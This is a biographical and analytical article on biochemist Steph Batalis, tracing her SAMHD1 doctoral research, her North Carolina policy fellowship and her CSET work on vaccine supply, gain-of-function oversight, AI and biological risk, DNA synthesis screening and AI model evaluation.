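# Steph Batalis: training in biochemistry and biosecurity policy research at Georgetown's CSET

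## From the laboratory to science policy, up to 2022

Steph Batalis is a biochemist and a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. She studies the intersection of artificial intelligence and the life sciences, particularly how new technologies will affect medical innovation and US defences against biological threats. She previously worked in a laboratory, then spent a year at a state-funded biotechnology organisation in North Carolina.

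CSET lists a B.A. and a Ph.D. on Batalis's staff profile. Her B.A. is in molecular and cellular biology from Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where she was an undergraduate research assistant for Marija Zanic. The university lists Zanic as an associate professor of cell and developmental biology, with further posts in biochemistry and chemical engineering. The laboratory's entry for Batalis, *Stephanie Batalis, B.A.*, puts her in the class of 2017. For her Ph.D., she studied biochemistry and molecular biology at the medical school of Wake Forest University in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. She focused on structural and computational biophysics, which uses physical measurement and computer models to work out the shapes of biological molecules. Thomas Hollis, a biochemist at the school, chaired her dissertation committee and was the last-named author, usually the laboratory's head, on the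 main paper from her doctorate.

### Doctoral research on SAMHD1

That doctorate concerned SAMHD1, a human enzyme that breaks down dNTPs, the four kinds of small molecule from which cells build DNA. Cells need to keep their dNTP levels within limits when they copy or repair DNA. By reducing the supply, SAMHD1 also hinders certain viruses, including HIV, which has to make a DNA copy of itself inside the cell. Mutations in the SAMHD1 gene cause Aicardi-Goutières syndrome, a severe autoimmune disease, and contribute to several cancers, including one form of leukaemia.

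Cells control many of their proteins by phosphorylation, in which one enzyme attaches a small, negatively charged cluster of atoms called a phosphate group to a particular spot on the protein and another enzyme removes it. On SAMHD1, itself an enzyme, an important spot is the 592nd amino acid, a threonine. Biologists had known for years that SAMHD1 with a phosphate there no longer holds back HIV. Laboratories disagreed about whether the phosphate switches SAMHD1 off, which was the obvious explanation. Some measured lower activity, but others measured no change, and if they were right, something else had to account for the lost defence.

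Batalis, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *SAMHD1 Phosphorylation at T592 Regulates Cellular Localization and S-phase Progression*, looked for the answer in where the enzyme is located in the cell. They used mutants because the natural protein in growing cultured cells is probably a mixture of molecules with and without the phosphate. One mutant has glutamic acid in place of the threonine, and the permanent negative charge of glutamic acid mimics the phosphate. The other has alanine, which cannot carry a phosphate. Comparing the two gives a much clearer contrast than the natural mixture allows, but glutamic acid only resembles a phosphate, and that resemblance was part of the dispute. Tang and colleagues had reported in 2015 that a phosphate-mimicking mutation impaired the enzyme.

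The team attached a fluorescent tag to each version of the protein and put it into two human cell lines, one cancerous and one not. Two independent researchers examined microscope images with the identifying labels removed and counted the cells that had tagged protein outside the nucleus, the compartment that holds the DNA. They counted at least 200 cells per time point, drawn from three or four independent experiments. The phosphate-imitating mutant appeared outside the nucleus in about 12% of cells, and the mutant that cannot take a phosphate appeared there about twice as often. The natural protein fell in between, as expected for a mixture of forms with and without the phosphate. The difference between the two mutants was statistically significant in both cell lines, with p-values of roughly 0.00002 and 0.0001.

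The team then added a growth factor, a signal that prompts cells to grow. Within ten minutes, more of the non-cancerous cells had natural SAMHD1 outside the nucleus, while the imitating mutant stayed where it was. The evidence for this step is weaker because the p-value for the natural protein's shift was 0.0499, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the team counted only whether a cell had any protein outside the nucleus, not how much. A different test in a third cell line, in which the team broke the cells open and measured the protein left in the nuclear portion, gave a similar result.

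The shift matters because growth factors also make cells produce reactive oxygen compounds. Hollis's group had shown earlier that these compounds oxidise SAMHD1 outside the nucleus and reversibly switch it off. In the new experiments, the team detected oxidation within 30 minutes in the natural protein and the phosphate-free mutant, but none in the imitating mutant. The mutation might have damaged the protein so that it could not react with oxidants, or could not work at all, so the team purified the proteins and tested them outside cells. The imitating mutant broke down dNTPs about as well as the natural protein and lost activity in nearly the same way when exposed to hydrogen peroxide. Its location was therefore the more likely reason that it escaped oxidation in living cells.

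An active enzyme that stays in the nucleus should interfere with DNA copying, and this one apparently did. Cells with the imitating mutant accumulated late in the copying phase and lacked a chemical marker of cells entering division. By the fifth day they had multiplied significantly less than cells with the natural enzyme, in both lines tested for growth. The error bars on the growth curves come from repeated measurements (three in one line and ten in the other) rather than repeated experiments, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

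Batalis and colleagues proposed that the phosphate controls where SAMHD1 is located, which in turn determines what it does. By their account, HIV makes its DNA copy outside the nucleus, so an enzyme confined to the nucleus would not reach the virus, no matter how active it was. They offered this only as a potential explanation, which seems right because the study included no experiments with infected cells.

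The dissertation covered this work and also examined how SAMHD1 binds directly to DNA. This binding helps bring repair machinery to broken strands and to places where copying has stalled, a role that does not depend on the enzyme's ability to break down dNTPs. Batalis (2022), in *SAMHD1*, found that DNA binds in the enzyme's regulatory site, the pocket where small molecules normally dock to switch the enzyme on. It was the first structural account of how SAMHD1 and DNA fit together. Her record lists X-ray crystallography, a method that derives a molecule's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, among the subjects. The finding bears on the thesis's recurring question of how one protein balances two jobs, because DNA and the activating molecules presumably cannot occupy the same pocket at once.

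### Writing for a wider public

None of this research was about biological threats or government. The first public sign of an interest beyond laboratory research is her writing for Massive Science, a website where scientists explained research to general readers. Her author page there, *Stephanie Batalis*, lists one article and one short note.

The note, from April 2021, described a tool that switches a protein on with blue light and off again in the dark. Biologists who want to know what one protein does among thousands need a way to turn it on and off. She had a similar problem in her own research, because a mutation like the one in her SAMHD1 experiments cannot be undone partway through.

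In *With a zap of electricity, scientists write a message into bacterial DNA*, Batalis described how Harris Wang's team at Columbia University stored the words "hello world!" as binary code in the DNA of living bacteria, using an electrical pulse to mark each 1 and the absence of a pulse to mark each 0. She explained that the method is appealing because DNA holds an enormous amount of data in very little space and bacteria make it cheaply, whereas custom-made strands are expensive. The researchers could still read the message after mixing the bacteria into potting soil, where unprotected DNA broke down in about six days. She also discussed the drawbacks at length. The error rate was probably too high for commercial use, and the message lost accuracy after about 80 generations of bacteria. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology reprinted the piece in its magazine, ASBMB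 Today, in June 2021. The article mentions the price of custom-made DNA only as a technical aside, but Batalis later wrote extensively about security checks in the industry that sells it.

### The North Carolina STEM Policy Fellowship

That summer she moved into policy through the North Carolina STEM Policy Fellowship, which gives people with new graduate degrees from the state's universities a year working in or close to state government. The idea dates from 2016, when two Duke University graduate students, Andrew George and Dan Keeley, studied whether a Californian scheme could work in North Carolina, according to the Duke Initiative for Science & Society's *NC STEM Policy Fellowship Prepares Researchers to Serve in State Offices*. North Carolina Sea Grant, a research and outreach programme at NC State University, took on running the fellowship, with matching money from the Burroughs Wellcome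 Fund, a private foundation. The fellowship began with two fellows in a pilot year, 2020–21.

North Carolina Sea Grant's *2021-2022 NC STEM Policy Fellowship* (2021) sets out the terms for the following cohort. Fellows worked 40 hours a week for twelve months from 1 August 2021. The $54,500 package included the stipend, health insurance costs, travel and training. Applicants needed an interest in state and national science policy and a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field, completed by 31 December 2021.

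Batalis belonged to this cohort, although a photo caption in the Duke notice that names her mentions 2022. The notice is dated only "Wed, Aug 11", and 11 August fell on a Wednesday in 2021 but on a Thursday in 2022. Duke also describes the group as the second class of fellows, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce places Matthew Kollman, another of the four people in the notice, in the 2021–2022 cohort. Wake Forest's repository added her dissertation on 15 January 2022, two weeks after the fellowship's deadline for degrees, but that would fit a degree completed in December. By then she had already been in her policy job for some months.

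The fellows began with a four-day training "bootcamp" in July 2021. Michael Waitzkin, deputy director of the Duke initiative, spoke about the role of science in the courts and how courts affect the use of science in policymaking. Matt Perault, also of Duke, discussed misinformation on social media. Jamie Vernon, who headed the scientific honour society Sigma Xi, covered how to communicate science for policy and how the media influence the policy agenda. Sigma Xi helped organise the bootcamp and wanted to build a network around the fellows, with similar schemes in other states in mind.

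Three of the four fellows then went to the state departments of commerce, environmental quality, and natural and cultural resources. Batalis, the fourth, went to the North Carolina Biotechnology Center (NCBiotech). *Biotech Manufacturing Apprenticeships* (Koslosky, Batalis and Kinoshita, 2025), a CSET report in which she returned to the state's life-science workforce, describes NCBiotech as a nonprofit public-private partnership funded mainly by the state legislature. The center's task is to develop the life sciences as part of North Carolina's economy.

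According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, life-science companies committed to invest $9.1 billion in North Carolina between 2020 and 2022 and to create 12,500 jobs, but they were having trouble finding workers. CSET's profile of Batalis describes her focus at NCBiotech as economic and workforce development in the state's life sciences. North Carolina Sea Grant's *2022 NC STEM Policy Fellowships* (2022) gives a more detailed description of her successor's job, which involved researching companies thinking of expanding in the state, presenting what North Carolina could offer them, and supporting a regular study of the drug-manufacturing workforce. Batalis's own duties may well have been similar, but the description covers the year that began in August 2022.

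Megan Damico, a later NCBiotech fellow, gives some sense of what the placement could teach a scientist, recalling in North Carolina Sea Grant's *Launching Careers* (2026) how it showed first-hand the way federal policy, grants and workforce development come together in NCBiotech's work. Damico stayed on there after the fellowship, while Batalis left for Washington.

### The move to CSET

Georgetown founded CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The centre studies how emerging technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security, and writes mainly for policymakers. It already had a biotechnology programme when Batalis was finishing her doctorate. CSET's staff page from January 2022 lists Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, as the programme's director.

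Research fellows at CSET work with documents, interviews and data. Batalis's work includes long reports, analyses of the scientific literature, opinion articles and comments to journalists. It also includes RFI responses, the written comments that organisations send to a government agency after it publishes a request for information. She often writes with colleagues. Her co-authors have included Katherine Quinn, a data scientist, and Vikram Venkatram, a research analyst, who are both named with her on CSET's *Bio-Risk* page.

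No public source appears to give the date she started at CSET. A full fellowship year would have ended in July 2022, and her name is on a CSET report on pandemic preparedness dated April 2023, so she arrived between those dates. She probably didn't arrive at the very end of that period, because her profile lists publications from newest to oldest, and a comment on a federal biotechnology initiative appears below that report. She submitted the comment with Venkatram and another CSET fellow, Caroline Schuerger.

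Three terms in Batalis's new field are easy to confuse. Biosafety covers measures that prevent accidental infection or release in laboratories, such as protective equipment and staff training. Biosecurity covers measures that prevent people from misusing pathogens, toxins and biological knowledge, such as controlling who has access to them. Biorisk is the chance of harm from a pathogen or toxin, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. American policy writers also use "biosecurity" more broadly, for everything that protects a country from biological threats, including a dependable supply of vaccines. Vaccines were among the first subjects Batalis worked on at CSET.

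## Pandemic preparedness, vaccines and gain-of-function research, to autumn 2023

CSET's staff entry for Batalis is dated August 2022, so she probably joined straight after her fellowship year. The earliest item on her CSET publication list is a comment she submitted with Caroline Schuerger and Vikram Venkatram on the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative, a federal effort to expand US capacity to make products with living cells. Schuerger, a biotechnology research fellow with a doctorate in the molecular sciences, had joined about a year before Batalis. Venkatram later wrote with Batalis on DNA synthesis screening.

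In CSET's *Comment to the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative*, the three urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to support vaccines and drugs from basic research to manufacturing. They asked for steady funding for research on a wide range of potential pandemic pathogens, tax credits for start-ups, government purchasing, and training for workers without degrees. They also wanted federal biosafety programmes to cover all research on pathogens that require high containment, because existing programmes covered only a fraction of it. For much of the evidence, the footnotes refer to CSET analyses that had not yet been published.

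### Vaccines and drugs for the next pandemic

In one of those analyses, *Viral Families and Disease X* (April 2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues asked how ready the United States was for a pandemic caused by a virus that had not yet emerged. Schuerger and Batalis wrote it with Katherine Quinn, the CSET data scientist; Amesh Adalja, an infectious-disease physician at Johns Hopkins University; and Anna Puglisi, the head of CSET's biotechnology work.

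Nobody can reliably predict which virus will cause the next pandemic, so the team proposed planning for families of related viruses. Researchers can sometimes adapt a drug or vaccine for one member of a family to another. Using assessments from Johns Hopkins, the team chose seven families with members that spread through the respiratory system, including the coronaviruses and influenza viruses. It searched for research papers and clinical trials from 2000 to 2019, excluding later years so that the surge of COVID-19 research would not dominate the results. It also searched for treatments and vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by November 2022.

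The FDA had approved only 43 products for all seven families. Companies made 30% of them solely abroad and 51% at a single site. The seven families accounted for 14% of research papers on viruses and 20% of clinical trials. These shares are weak evidence of neglect, since researchers have good reason to study viruses that are killing people now, whether or not they could cause a pandemic. The timing of the research is stronger evidence. Influenza papers and trials rose sharply after the 2009 pandemic and later fell back. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004, coronavirus papers increased but clinical trials did not.

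Schuerger and colleagues recommended that the government add the seven families to its preparedness plans and fund research on them before an emergency. Drug companies have little reason to develop a product for an outbreak that may never happen, so the team also wanted the government to create a market, for instance by guaranteeing purchases for the national stockpile. Some products could go through early trials and then be set aside until needed. The team also recommended bringing manufacturing to the United States and spreading it over more sites.

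The following month, Batalis and Puglisi (2023) tried to establish in *A Shot of Resilience* where companies make the vaccines that Americans use. They read the FDA's public documents, many of them heavily redacted, on 73 licensed vaccines. They found at least one US manufacturing site for 32% of the vaccines and only foreign sites for 40%, and could not determine where the rest were made. Their statement that the country relies on foreign makers for most of its vaccines therefore holds only among those whose origin they could trace.

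Vaccine manufacturing lacked spare capacity. The FDA had licensed 63% of the vaccines for production at only one facility each, and four facilities made 29 of the 73. Batalis and Puglisi gave the example of Merck. A malware attack in 2017 left the company so short of its own vaccine, Gardasil 9, that it borrowed doses worth $240 million from the government's emergency reserve. A replacement factory can take two to five years or more to build and staff, and the FDA has to approve each new site separately.

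They recommended that the government protect vaccine plants as critical infrastructure, stockpile routine vaccines and publish more about where vaccines are made. To increase capacity, they proposed public purchasing, help for foreign buyers of American vaccines, and worker training, which had been part of Batalis's job in North Carolina. All the foreign sites they identified were in Canada, Israel and Europe. They argued that even friendly suppliers depend on long shipping routes, which COVID-19 had disrupted. But a second plant in an allied country would also protect against a fire or a cyberattack, so their figures support spare capacity more strongly than domestic production.

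Batalis's first listed publication on AI, a short piece with Schuerger and Venkatram, came soon afterwards. It was about large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. According to CSET, it covered the models' contributions to meaningful advances in drug discovery, genetics and precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient.

### Mapping gain-of-function research

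Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger function, while loss-of-function research weakens or removes one. The policy dispute is about pathogens. A weakened virus can serve as a vaccine, as with chickenpox, but a strengthened one could start an outbreak if it escaped or someone released it. Researchers sometimes add a function for ordinary medical reasons. For example, they may need a version of a human virus that infects mice so they can test a drug in animals before giving it to people.

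The dispute over gain-of-function research became prominent about a decade before Batalis joined it, when two research teams made avian influenza more transmissible. The Obama administration paused federal funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronavirus diseases in 2014, and the government replaced the pause with a review process in 2017. COVID-19 revived the dispute because some people suspected that gain-of-function research had produced the virus, whose origin remains contested. By mid-2023, Florida had banned such research, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the federal government, had proposed wider oversight.

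In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much of this research there was, who did it and how much of it was risky. The team again included Quinn and Puglisi, along with Ronnie Kinoshita, a survey research analyst, and Owen J. Daniels, a CSET fellow. The team adapted the advisory board's definition and counted any study that changed, in either direction, how a pathogen grows, spreads or causes illness, or how well immunity and medicine work against it.

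No existing index term identifies such papers, so the team trained a computer program to find them. The team started with PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical records, and used publication type and subject tags to narrow the field to 159,227 candidates. Subject experts then supplied 201 rules of thumb. For instance, the word "recombinant" counted towards including a paper, and "human trial" counted against it. The team combined the rules to give each paper a rough label, then used the labelled papers to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The work matches Quinn's field, although the report does not list individual contributions.

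The experts checked the program by reading samples of papers. They estimated that it found 80% of the qualifying papers and that 58% of the papers it selected qualified. The total of about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 is therefore uncertain. Schuerger and colleagues describe the 7,000 in one place as papers likely to qualify and in another as an estimate of those that do, and at 58% accuracy the two could differ by thousands. The percentages are more dependable because they come from 488 papers that the experts classified by hand.

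Researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53% of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%. These shares overlap because a joint paper counts for both countries, and American researchers worked with researchers in China more often than with those in any other country. China's real share may be higher, since the search covered only English-language records. The search also missed unpublished company research.

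About 29% of the papers reported both gains and losses of function, and nearly twice as many reported a loss as a gain. Vaccine development accounted for 24% of all the papers, 35% of those reporting only losses and 13% of those reporting only gains. The team also sorted the work by biosafety level, the four-step scale of laboratory precautions used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About 68% of the papers involved pathogens at level 2 or slightly above, 25% at level 3 and under 1% at level 4.

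The level 4 figure can be too reassuring. Level 4 is for exotic, life-threatening pathogens with no available treatment, but level 3 already includes pathogens that can travel through the air and kill. The levels also describe the pathogen before anyone modifies it, and critics worry about what it becomes afterwards.

The team concluded from these results that the research would be hard to regulate. Gain- and loss-of-function studies use the same methods, so a rule against a method would also restrict vaccine work. Scientists often cannot predict whether a change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen. Controls on gene-editing tools would miss the roughly one-fifth of studies that did not need those tools. The team also surveyed researchers and suggested that fear of losing funding might keep them out of the public debate, but the survey received only 14 responses, nine of them complete.

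### The argument over limits

Batalis and Schuerger discussed the findings for general readers in Think Global Health on 29 September 2023. They argued that the danger of gain-of-function research depends on how scientists use it, and mainly on the pathogen and whether the experiment uses animals, such as pigs or monkeys, that could pass an infection to people. Most of the studies they had reviewed involved neither the most dangerous pathogens nor the riskiest animals, so they thought a blanket restriction would do more harm than good. They wanted rules aimed at the riskier studies, definitions clear enough for scientists to know in advance whether a rule applied to them, and money for biosafety staff and training.

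On 16 October Batalis sent the White House science office a more detailed proposal under her name alone. The office was considering changes to two federal policies on risky biological research. In *RFI Response*, Batalis (2023) proposed a risk matrix, a grid that would make reviewers consider the features of an experiment together with its predicted results. She pointed out that several moderate risks can add up to a high one. Predictions alone are not enough either. In one study from the CSET sample, a mutated virus multiplied faster in cell culture but caused less disease in mice.

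Batalis therefore asked for a way to report unexpected results and for oversight throughout a project. She wanted the government to say how certain a prediction must be before a result counts as "reasonably anticipated", and to consult experts on which outcomes should be of concern. She also supported ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and for surveillance of circulating pathogens, reasoning that the risk depends on what an experiment could create, whatever its purpose.

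This put her close to some advocates of stricter oversight. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, strongly supported the advisory board in *Mitigating Risks from Dual Use Research* (2023), which it filed five days before her comment. Batalis also endorsed several of the board's recommendations, but warned that universities and agencies would need more staff and money to carry them out.

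Others wanted the research to stop. A Senate bill introduced in January 2023 would have ended federal research funding for institutions that conduct gain-of-function studies, according to Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?* That March, Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, told a House committee that COVID-19 may have come from an accidental leak involving such work. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said that "the conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics" (quoted in Reason, 2025), and that an accident could cause one. The benefit is hard to demonstrate. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) says the work may or may not help scientists anticipate dangerous mutations.

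Batalis and Schuerger reply that scientists need to study dangerous pathogens to prepare for outbreaks, and that broad bans would also stop much harmless and useful work. This is a good answer to the Senate bill, which would have cut off whole institutions, but a weaker one to a narrow ban. Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University told Upworthy Science that only "a very, very, very small subset" of research could create a potential pandemic pathogen. If so, a ban on that subset would spare most vaccine research, and the harm from a single escape could outweigh the benefits of thousands of safe studies. CSET's count of papers cannot settle the matter because it measures how common risky work is, not how bad an accident would be.

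The harder problem for a narrow ban is deciding what to prohibit when scientists cannot foresee their results. Supporters of a halt can argue that this unpredictability calls for more caution. Batalis partly accepts this in her comment, since she would bring more experiments under review, but she would still allow some risky work with safeguards.

In July 2026 the US government prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines this as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. The policy replaced oversight rules from 2024 and restricts research abroad. Agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, and implementation was planned for mid-November. In the meantime, NIH kept the projects it had already flagged on hold.

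ASPR, the government's health-emergency preparedness office, says in its summary *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. The American Society for Microbiology disagrees about the likely effect. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into illness. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will leave scientists less sure what the government will fund. Batalis and Schuerger had made much the same complaint about the rules in force in 2023.

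## AI and biological risk, late 2023 to early 2025

While Batalis was commenting on the rules for risky research, public attention was moving to AI. In July 2023 AI leaders warned Congress that it could help people create biological weapons. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which included a section on biological threats. In November Batalis wrote an article for the magazine Foreign Policy about the fear that chatbots would give people instructions for biological weapons.

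According to CSET, Batalis suggested considering how much scientific knowledge people can find without a chatbot, refining the policies for publishing dual-use research (work that can serve both good and harmful ends), and tightening the screening of custom DNA orders. None of these suggestions would change the chatbots themselves. She welcomed Biden's executive order on AI because it required DNA synthesis screening for federally funded research. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, which she wrote with Venkatram the same month, explains that the order also required the government to assess how AI might increase biological risk.

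### Users, tools and threats

Batalis began her December 2023 CSET explainer, *AI and Biorisk*, with what people could do without AI. She divided them into those with little or no scientific knowledge and those who understand research techniques. Beginners can learn the basic concepts from ordinary teaching materials. In the United States alone, more than 160,000 students passed the Advanced Placement biology exam in 2022. But much of this teaching includes no laboratory practice, and beginners need practical skill as well as information. Experienced scientists can already reproduce or modify pathogens using published research and their own training, as gain-of-function researchers have done for decades.

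She then asked what two kinds of AI would add. Chatbots can save beginners time by finding sources, explaining jargon and combining scattered information into a plan. Batalis thought it was unclear whether they were better than an internet search, since their answers may be wrong or incomplete. She also pointed out that a chatbot's reputation could itself attract people who had assumed that biological weapons were beyond them. For experts, chatbots would mostly save time on routine tasks.

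Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design molecules or other parts of living systems. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but some could also help design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2023 these tools offered more to experts than to beginners, because users needed scientific and programming knowledge to choose a tool, set it up, judge its predictions and test them in a laboratory.

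Chatbots learn from existing text, so they are best suited to known pathogens and toxins, although they might suggest ideas for new ones. Design tools can contribute to both, but Batalis expected them to affect new or modified threats most.

Harm could also be unintended. A chatbot might leave out a safety precaution, and a design that a tool predicts is harmless might be dangerous in a living organism. The design could hurt people only if someone made it and let it escape.

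Batalis drew three conclusions:

- Biorisk is already possible without AI, even from non-experts. Governments therefore need layered safeguards, meaning several independent protections at different steps, so that none has to stop every threat.
- The risk depends on who is using which tool and for what, so each policy should target a defined scenario. Conditions on federal research grants, for example, can make funded research safer but are unlikely to stop a lone attacker, who would not apply for a grant.
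- Existing biosafety and biosecurity rules need to be clearer and stronger, as she had told the White House science office in October. Rules on gain-of-function research already apply when a scientist turns a dangerous digital design into a real organism.

Batalis's first conclusion is about what is possible, and leaves open how likely it is. Widely available teaching shows that beginners can learn the basics, but not how many could finish the work, or how many more could with AI. She also limited her assessment to the tools of autumn 2023. She identified one development that could change it: a chatbot that could take a request in plain language, run the right design tool and explain the results. Early versions existed, but she judged them too immature to carry a beginner through the whole process.

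### A framework for layered safeguards

A year later, Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, turned the idea of layered safeguards into a framework. She traced two pathways to harm, one in which a malicious actor makes and releases a pathogen or toxin, and one in which legitimate research leads to a laboratory accident. Both begin with planning and design, done only on paper or a computer, and continue to physical execution, when someone could become infected. She then matched policy options, many of which other experts had already proposed, to the steps and outcomes on these pathways.

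| Phase | Step or outcome | Main policy options |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Forming an idea | Better disease surveillance and better ways to trace an agent to its source, to deter attackers |
| Planning and design | Planning the research | Safeguards on AI models; biosafety and biosecurity training |
| Planning and design | Obtaining research funding | Safety and reporting conditions on grants |
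| Physical execution | Acquiring materials | Monitoring or restricting risky materials, including DNA synthesis screening |
| Physical execution | Laboratory work | Customer checks and security standards for companies that provide research services |
| Physical execution | Release or exposure | Intelligence and police work against attackers; stronger laboratory biosafety against accidents |
| Physical execution | Spread of infection | Surveillance, and preparation of tests, drugs and vaccines |
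| Physical execution | Publication of findings | More consistent journal policies; a review of risks and benefits before publication |

The exercise found that some safeguards work on both pathways and others on only one, so policymakers need to decide which they are trying to block. It also found that the many federal agencies responsible for biological threats need to coordinate better, and that the government lacks a clear definition of the outcomes it considers dangerous, which makes it hard to set priorities or test safeguards.

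Batalis found that only one of the main federal oversight mechanisms she examined, the Federal Select Agent Program, applied to research regardless of who funded it. That program controls certain high-risk pathogens and toxins. The government had less power over other privately funded research and knew less about it. She suggested that private funders could add their own safety reviews, and that new oversight would be needed to cover the rest.

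Batalis argued that the United States should adopt imperfect safeguards now while developing better ones. An incomplete list of dangerous pathogens, for example, still reduces risk compared with no list. But her framework doesn't rank the options or estimate how much risk each would remove. A government with a limited budget would need the missing definition of dangerous outcomes to choose well what to do first.

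Customer checks are one safeguard that could work at several steps. The company or developer checks whether customers are who they claim to be, have suitable credentials and have a legitimate need. In the planning phase, developers could check people who want to use a powerful biological model or a sensitive dataset. In the physical phase, companies could check people who order DNA or pay for laboratory services.

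An AI developer can check users only while it controls access to the model, and academic groups have released many biological design tools for anyone to download. A DNA company has more control because it has to deliver a physical product. Checking is expensive for both because there are so many research institutions, new companies have no reputation and scientists often change jobs. Some experts have proposed a central verification service to share the work. Even a perfect check would do little to prevent accidents, since a qualified scientist with a good reason to order something would pass it, so laboratory biosafety has to address that risk.

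### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening checks both the customer and the requested sequence. In *Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Batalis and Schuerger, with Gigi Gronvall and Matthew Walsh of Johns Hopkins University, examined how AI would affect this screening. They concluded that the government should require companies to screen orders as soon as possible, but warned that biological design tools would make such a rule less effective over time. They also made six recommendations to the US government. The analysis drew on the team's experience rather than new experiments, so it does not measure how quickly screening would weaken. CSET's 2024 summary of the paper, published under the same title, adds that AI could strengthen the safeguards.

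Batalis and Venkatram discussed the practical difficulties in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article of 7 April 2025, which CSET's *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA* (2025) introduces. One difficulty is that companies have to judge people as well as sequences. In a passage that appears in *Cómo impedir que los bioterroristas compren ADN peligroso*, a notice from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), they said that deciding which genuine scientists to trust with a risky sequence is subjective. They expected the decision to become harder as the list of such sequences grew.

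*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, published in July 2026, describes cost as a major reason why more companies have not adopted screening. It cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer is legitimate, and examines whether AI could do part of the checking.

From the start, the federal rule that Batalis had welcomed covered only researchers with federal grants. It told them to buy only from companies that screened, but didn't require companies to screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that the government funds about 75% of life-science research and urged Congress to close the remaining "25% risk gap". That figure probably understates the gap for deliberate misuse, because it measures a share of research and, as Batalis had pointed out, a lone attacker would be unlikely to seek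 a federal grant.

The rule's legal basis then became uncertain. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, about seven weeks after Batalis published her framework. The detailed screening framework was a separate document, issued by the White House science office, and researchers were due to comply with it by April. On 5 May Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the order for creating uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. EBRC, an engineering-biology research consortium, called for regular updates to screening standards in its June comment on the order, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025). The deadline passed in early August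 2025. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still couldn't determine whether the office had replaced the framework, according to Legis1, which covers Congress.

### How to test an AI model

On 3 December 2024 Batalis and Venkatram responded to a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Safety Institute had asked how to make chemical and biological AI models safer. They distinguished the question "Is it capable?", which concerns the model alone, from "Is it useful?", which concerns what a person can do with the model. Evaluators can answer the first with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For the second, they can run an uplift study, which compares people with and without access to the model.

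Neither benchmarks nor uplift studies directly estimate danger. A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model can help with a real project. Uplift studies come closer, but their participants differ in ways that are hard to control for. Batalis and Venkatram cited a 2024 RAND study of planning for a biological attack, in which the participants' expertise probably affected the results more than access to a language model did. The study also looked at planning, which is different from carrying out an attack.

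Asking whether a biological design tool could produce something harmful is uninformative, because the answer is nearly always yes. A model that can make a useful protein more stable can do the same for a toxin, since the same physics applies to both. A model that fails to design harmful molecules may just be bad at designing molecules in general.

For the same reason, the two were cautious about removing sensitive data from training. They accepted that it might be possible to define a small, clearly risky subset, but thought a wider restriction would make models worse at legitimate research and could even leave them unable to recognise the kinds of molecule they should avoid. They asked NIST to set standards for biological data instead, because many databases record similar information in incompatible ways.

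### The evidence from 2026

Batalis's central claim is that biorisk exists without AI and that focusing on AI can hide older gaps. Few people dispute that biorisk exists without AI. People disagree about how much AI adds to it, and the later evidence on that is mixed.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Participants had to do the work, which addressed the weakness Batalis and Venkatram had identified in planning studies. The result supports Batalis's view that a lack of practical skill holds beginners back. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and it didn't test experts or stronger models released later.

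AI models do much better on written questions. The signatories of GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* state that AI systems now beat PhD virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. This doesn't contradict the trial, because a correct answer doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the procedure. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

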